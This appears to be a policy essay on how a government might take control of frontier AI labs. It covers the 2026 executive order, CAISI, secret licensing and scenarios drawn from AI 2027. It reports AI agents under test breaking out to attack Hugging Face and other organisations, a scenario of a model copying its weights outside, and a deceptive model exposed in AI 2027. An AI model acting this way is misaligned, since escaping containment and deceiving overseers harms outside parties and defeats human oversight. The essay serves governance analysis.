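This kind of collaboration is hard to repeat for misaligned AI. The NNSA has decades of classified knowledge about nuclear weapons, but no agency has comparable knowledge of models that deceive their overseers. AI companies know more about such models than the government does, so they would have to do most of the teaching.

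Security agencies seem to give AI developers the least help with protecting model weights. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they advise developers to route an agent's network access through a monitored gateway and to watch any channel it could use to copy weights. This advice is useful for containing a model, but RAND's upper security levels require keeping out foreign intelligence services, which takes warnings about particular spies and other help that a published checklist can't supply.

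### The order of 2 June 2026

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and the White House began drafting an executive order. A May draft would have asked developers to share such models with the government for up to 90 days before release, while some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump withdrew the draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). On 2 June, he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

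Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" gets the model, and helps the government choose those partners. The partners also get the model before the public, and are supposed to use it to make critical infrastructure more secure, so the government may see a model well before its public release. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

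The order leaves out a good deal that would matter in a takeover.

| Subject | What the order provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | A classified test of hacking ability | Biological and nuclear weapons, deception, loss of control |
| Who decides | The NSA's director | An appeal or an outside check |
| A bad result | The government shares its assessment "as appropriate" | Any duty or power to delay the release |
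| Developers that decline | A statement that the order authorises no compulsory licensing | What, if anything, happens to them |
| Trusted partners | The government and the developer choose them together | Criteria for choosing |
| Openness | Nothing | A duty to publish the rules or report to Congress |

Under the order, a developer could learn on day 30 that its model had alarmed the NSA and still release the model on day 31. The government would have to use some other power to stop the release.

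### The first six months

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was awkward for the theory, because CAISI, which is part of that department, had worked with Anthropic for well over a year. Either CAISI's experts had a say and their knowledge didn't produce a very precise order, or they had no say and the testing agreement had put Anthropic in touch with the wrong people.

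OpenAI then announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, limiting access to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, the administration reportedly gave the "green light" for a broad launch. The delay was short, but the order had contained nothing about officials approving a public release.

Officials finished the framework for early access by 1 August and briefed companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, which leaves researchers and allied governments without them. The White House still hadn't published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that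 the framework covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Several officials review it, rather than a single office.

Officials also reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This timing helps officials find out what hackers could do with a product, but it does much less to prepare them for a takeover, because the developer has already decided whether to keep training the model and whether to let its own staff use it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than after a launch, and officials who see only finished models will know least about the testing stage.

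CAISI has meanwhile become weaker. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that CAISI could keep evaluating models internally, but that it was unclear whether it could still share its findings publicly. Some officials thought the June order had given CAISI's existing job to a new group. An Associated Press report published by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, says that Chris Fall resigned as director after a few months, that his successor is only acting director, and that the centre gets $10 million a year. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

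CAISI still publishes some of its work, though it seems to find it easier to publish its methods than its findings about a particular American model. It has worked with Scale AI on a chemistry test of 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even the questions they identified as risky, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. On 24 November, CAISI asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives its user (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

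The latest contact went better. In early December, officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies will each hire an outside auditor by 31 December and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January. The participants also repeated the government's view that the companies' recent discoveries about cryptography were not an immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic had disclosed its attack on new encryption standards only days earlier. Officials who already have contacts at the laboratories can apparently assess alarming news quickly, though outsiders cannot check the assessment.

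### Whether to alert governments at all

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, asked in 2025 whether safety advocates should tell governments how powerful AGI could be. He thinks that once governments take AGI seriously, they will probably want it and want to stop others from building it. He doesn't know whether they will do so in time to limit the number of projects, or whether that would be good. Publicising the reasons for government control might be one of the few ways advocates can influence the outcome, so he wants someone to work out whether they should encourage or discourage it.

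Like the commenter who used the urn analogy, he thinks fewer AGI projects would mean fewer chances of building a misaligned system, and that governments are usually more patient than companies. He also shares the common worries that state control could concentrate power in dangerous hands and start a race between states.

Herd distinguishes two messages that a briefing might convey, that an AGI under someone's control would be enormously powerful and that nobody may be able to control it. He doubts that governments will act on the risk of losing control out of moral duty, but expects security officials to grasp AGI's power sooner than politicians do. An official who grasps only its power has a strong reason to race to build it.

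A briefing for security officials can be written to make caution more likely. It should include cases where a model disobeyed its own developers, because a weapon that may turn on its owner is less tempting. It should also offer an alternative to racing, such as a plan for verifying a joint pause. Herd's favourite precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep other countries from getting the bomb. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because the two kept competing with each other. A race is more likely if officials believe China is a few months behind, or if they hear about AGI mainly from companies that want contracts.

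Who hears the briefing also matters. Herd quotes an acquaintance's distinction between cautious officials who have managed nuclear deterrence for decades and the kind who ran Iran–Contra, the secret 1980s scheme to sell arms to Iran and fund rebels in Nicaragua. Advocates can try to brief the first kind, but they can't control who reads the memo afterwards.

Mythos was a real example of such a briefing. It demonstrated what AI could do to computer networks, and within weeks it had made the government both more careful about AI and more eager to use it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June order on testing and a presidential memorandum issued a few days later. The memorandum directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to its use, but also requires rigorous testing first.

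Events have partly answered Herd's question since he asked it. A government that has ordered its agencies to write "super intelligence" in official documents no longer needs to be told that AI is powerful, though its officials may not understand the term. The main effect of staying silent now would be that officials hear about AGI from people who want to sell it. They still need to hear the second message, about control.

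### Secret licensing

The strongest criticism of the June arrangements is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. It argues that the President now decides when companies may release frontier models, although Congress never gave him that authority. Once Anthropic's models were no longer on the market, no other developer could treat a White House request as optional. Because the framework is secret, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's.

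The administration can reply that the order disclaims any licensing. Others defend the secrecy on national security grounds and say the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank generally hostile to regulation, told the same outlet that there may be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, because someone could use the test questions to train a model to pass, but couldn't cheat by knowing who does the reviewing or how to appeal.

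The charge of licensing rests on one restriction and one request, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But if its description is accurate, the government already has the final say over some releases, and a limited form of state control has begun without an announcement. This power depends on fear of the White House, so it disappears when the President loses interest, and he can use it against a careful company as easily as a reckless one. That makes it a poor safeguard even for safety advocates who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace it with a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

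A smaller reform would leave the decision with the NSA but let someone else check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch its errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time, which is a real drawback when the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

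### Narrow tests, captured evaluators and military use

Security agencies may also learn only about the dangers they already worry about. The June order supports this criticism, since its tests cover only hacking. The best evidence against it is the guidance of 16 October, in which the NSA and its partners define a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cyberattack targets a computer system. An agent that makes payments or contacts outsiders without authorisation would count, but one that an attacker had tricked into doing so would not. So the agencies have started to take loss of control seriously, probably because of what happened over the summer. They are much less likely to test for power concentration, because an agency that answers to the President can hardly publish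 an evaluation of how well a model would help him stay in office illegally.

Evaluators can be captured by the companies they test. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that academics often depend on companies for computing power. Companies also give CAISI access voluntarily, so its staff know that a company might withdraw access after a harsh evaluation. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which could mean that it respects the centre or that it finds the centre undemanding.

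The White House can also capture evaluators. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings might now be changed or suppressed, while others thought that being closer to the President could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, and both could happen. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office defends open publication because it helps later researchers. Publication also gives some protection against pressure, since an official who wants a finding softened has to act before it is published. Research centres like those the Federation of American Scientists proposes would be more independent of the companies, but the government would fund them.

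The worry about militarisation is hardest to answer in the case of the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. A month of near-exclusive access to a powerful hacking model would help it do both. Under the order, the government's access should be subject to restrictions on "use", but any details are in the unpublished framework.

A developer can reply that the military has been using Claude since 2024 and already knew AI was useful without CAISI's help. Refusing to cooperate on tests would leave soldiers with the same models and less knowledge of how they fail. This is a good argument for telling the Pentagon about failures, but a weaker one for handing over a model with its safeguards removed. Developers could reasonably insist that evaluators use such a model only for testing and keep logs that an inspector general can read.

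### A relationship that would help in a takeover

Most current channels would be of limited use in a takeover because they depend on a few individuals and deal mainly with hacking. CAISI, for example, has had two directors and an acting one since April. A developer therefore needs named contacts in several agencies, each with a deputy. Some of them should be career staff likely to stay when the administration changes. The safety team should also have its own contacts. If officials know only the company's lobbyists, they won't know whom to ask for advice when they take over the training run.

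The two sides also need shared thresholds for dangers other than hacking. For each danger, they could write down which test result requires a phone call, how soon the call must be made, and what each side will do in the first day. The October practices define some useful terms, including severity scores and near-misses, and recommend that developers voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA. Agreed thresholds might also prevent an unnecessary takeover, because an official who knows that researchers expected a result at this stage is less likely to panic when it arrives.

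Laboratories and agencies won't know whether these arrangements work unless they rehearse them. CISA ran a first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 people from government and industry. A more useful exercise for this purpose would include a possible state takeover. In one possible scenario, a laboratory's monitors find at six on a Friday evening that a model in training has copied some of its weights to an outside server. At eight, the NSA hears that a foreign intelligence service has the copy. At nine, the White House asks whether it should take control of the data centre. The players would learn whether the official who answers the phone has any authority, whether a Canadian head of safety may join a classified call, and who can stop the training run if the chief executive refuses to.

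They should then play it again with the roles reversed, so that the safety team wants to stop the run and the White House orders it to continue. Agencies will probably like this version less, but it is the one developers have practiced least.

After a takeover, contacts in the executive branch become less useful as outside checks because they work for the people running the project, whereas members of Congress do not. Several senators have already written to the administration asking about the secret framework, and in August Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Developers could regularly brief committee staff from both parties, in classified sessions where necessary, so that some people outside the executive know what the models can do before a dispute arises. They could also ask for a clause in their testing agreements that lets them show Congress whatever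 they show the agencies. Such a clause is easier to get while their participation is still voluntary, even if only formally.

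## How the cause and speed of a takeover change the plan

Briefing congressional staff may do a lot of good if the government takes over a laboratory one contract at a time, but it does little good if the takeover happens overnight. The table compares four possible causes of a takeover: an AI accident or attack that alarms the public, a rival state's breakthrough or a war, the financial failure of a laboratory, and slow absorption through contracts. The entries are judgements, based largely on the cases in earlier sections.

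| | Accident or attack | Rival's breakthrough or war | Financial failure | Slow absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for outsiders to act | Days to weeks | Hours to weeks | Weeks to a few months | Years |
| What officials want most | To show the public that the danger is over | Speed and secrecy | To keep the models running and out of foreign hands | A reliable supply on their own terms |
| Who has bargaining power | Officials, and whoever can explain what went wrong | The President | Creditors, key staff and any rival buyer | Developers with plenty of other customers |
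| Draft rules | Very useful if they fit the accident | Useful only if they are short and cause little delay | Useful as conditions for rescue money | Useful in each new contract or law |
| Cleared staff | Can help investigate at once | Essential, because nobody else will get in | Useful if they haven't already left | More people have time to get clearances |
| Agency contacts | Most useful in the first few days | Useful if they reach the President's advisers | Of little use unless they include the Treasury | Useful, but officials keep changing |
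| Legal challenges | Weeks or months | The same, and judges may defer to the President | Fast, because a bankruptcy judge is already in charge | Possible only against a formal decision |

In the two fastest scenarios, people can use only the preparations they finished beforehand. A security clearance that takes six months comes too late, and even a strong lawsuit may too. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills eight weeks after it began. That was quick for a court, but a laboratory might finish training a model in that time.

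In a war, supporters of state control will hardly need to argue for it, but they will struggle to attach conditions. Opponents have their best chance if the state absorbs developers gradually, while developers can still refuse and Congress has time to act. Draft rules are probably most useful after an accident or a bankruptcy, when officials want a plan and may not have one.

The hardest entries to fill in were bargaining power after a financial failure and legal challenges during slow absorption.

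### Bargaining over a bankrupt laboratory

No frontier developer has failed yet, so the closest precedents come from the financial crisis of 2008. That September, the Federal Reserve agreed within days to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion in exchange for almost 80% of the company. In 2009, General Motors went through bankruptcy in about 40 days, after which the US government owned roughly 61% of it. The government could largely set the terms because nobody else would provide the money.

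A laboratory would be harder to rescue than a car maker because much of its value is in people who can leave. If 200 researchers took other jobs during those 40 days, the government would have bought little more than model weights and debts. Key researchers would therefore have considerable bargaining power, and creditors would have some if another company wanted the weights. The safety team would have very little because it earns no revenue, and a company short of money might have cut it months earlier.

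The President might also be in a hurry. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, Trump sees the industry as an engine for the American stock market. He would therefore probably want to calm investors before anyone negotiated about safety.

Still, a company that can't pay its bills will find it hard to refuse conditions, and banks that took rescue money in the last financial crisis had to limit their executives' pay. Advocates could have a page of conditions ready for the Treasury, such as a protected budget for the safety team, bonuses for safety staff who stay, and continued access for outside evaluators. The obvious plan for this case is Schneier and Sanders' proposal for public ownership, which isn't mainly about safety.

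### Finding something to sue over

If the state takes control of AI companies gradually, lawyers have years to prepare but may never get a government decision they can challenge. In June, OpenAI said that government approval of its GPT-5.6 customers shouldn't become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). But OpenAI had agreed to a request, so it had no order to challenge in court.

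In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding who could use the newest models, which companies had previously decided themselves. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, which would leave a company whose release was blocked with no official decision to appeal.

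Even a formal decision may end before a court can rule on it. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days. Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's blacklisting went further and had mixed results, which Harris and Cho describe in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. By 1 May, about two months after the blacklisting, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, so it may no longer need Anthropic even if Anthropic wins every remaining case.

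Lawyers might therefore achieve more by helping write a law that forces the government to make formal decisions. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the most advanced models to get approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The Act would give the government more formal power, but a developer would have a written refusal to show a judge. A more modest law could require officials to put every such request in writing and report it to Congress.

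### The merger in AI 2027

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that combines an alarming discovery about AI with a race against China. OpenBrain, an American company, has built an AI system that may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee that oversees the company votes 6–4 to slow down.

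OpenBrain then quickly vets several dozen outside alignment researchers, making its team of experts about five times larger. They question isolated copies of the system about its past research. The copies contradict each other, and the researchers gather enough evidence of deception to shut the system down. Its replacement reasons in readable English, so people can usually tell what it is planning. But it makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for the old system, and DeepCent catches up.

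To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President negotiates with the heads of the other American developers. He then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading ones and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The chief executives don't sue and accept token payments for their chips. In return, they and many of their staff join the merged project.

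A real takeover would probably go less smoothly than the one in the slower ending of *AI 2027*. In that ending, the outside researchers start work almost immediately, which would be possible only if they already had clearances. The merger also causes no serious delay, although a few months of reorganisation could have put DeepCent ahead. A critic in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario as a whole but says the slower ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and considers only the race ending realistic.

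After the merger, power rests with an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals. Members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the most powerful models, so nobody can secretly use a model to plot against the rest.

These rules protect the committee's members from each other, but not the public. As the 2028 election approaches, members argue about who may use the AI as a campaign adviser. They give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle. They expect Congress, the courts and the public to object if the committee decides the election, so the most reliable restraint on them still comes from outside the committee. They also wonder whether anything should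 keep the committee from becoming too power-hungry, but mostly put that question off.

The scenario doesn't present the committee as a good solution. A footnote compares it to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a small group "who really can cut out all posterity in what shape they please". In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

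The group later recommended almost the opposite of a merger in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, force laboratories to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan is deliberately a bit optimistic, because it assumes the government follows its recommendations.

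### The Hugging Face attack and what followed

A small version of the accident scenario happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when the agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI only concluded from its own investigation on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An official who wanted to intervene in the first week therefore wouldn't have known which laboratory's agents were involved.

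Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down the most powerful AI systems, and fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

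One of Barnett and Scher's roughly 400 open research questions is how to learn the right lessons from an AI emergency. The Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November, shows how easily a quick response can miss what went wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training without needing the government's help. In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

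By 29 July, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators, the only one of these steps it could take alone. Altman and Elon Musk supported the call.

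Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising concerns about AI and has repeatedly called warnings about it a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress. The voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force followed within three weeks. In early December, Reuters reported that the companies that had signed the accord had promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. By then, the government had still not passed a law or ordered a slowdown.

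Not everything the government did was a response to the attack. It had used stronger powers in June, before the attack, mainly because officials feared that new models could help hackers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as an apparent move "in the other direction", towards self-policing. The attack may have helped bring about the accord, but so may Amodei's essay, Anthropic's incidents and an election five weeks away.

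The election result is also hard to interpret. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. Many voters may have been thinking about electricity prices.

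These events are weak evidence of what would follow a larger disaster, since nobody died in the attack. They suggest that an alarming accident need not lead to a takeover if the President thinks slowing down would be worse than the danger. He mostly wanted reassurance from the companies, which they could give without changing who was in charge.

The new Congress may want more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cross-party House caucus on AI safety, launched in November, plans to act as a rapid-response body that investigates AI incidents and advises Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes and all Democrats support overriding a veto, they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

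Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three serious bills, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models may improve. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency power to halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could halt a dangerous model but might have no evaluators inside the company to identify it.
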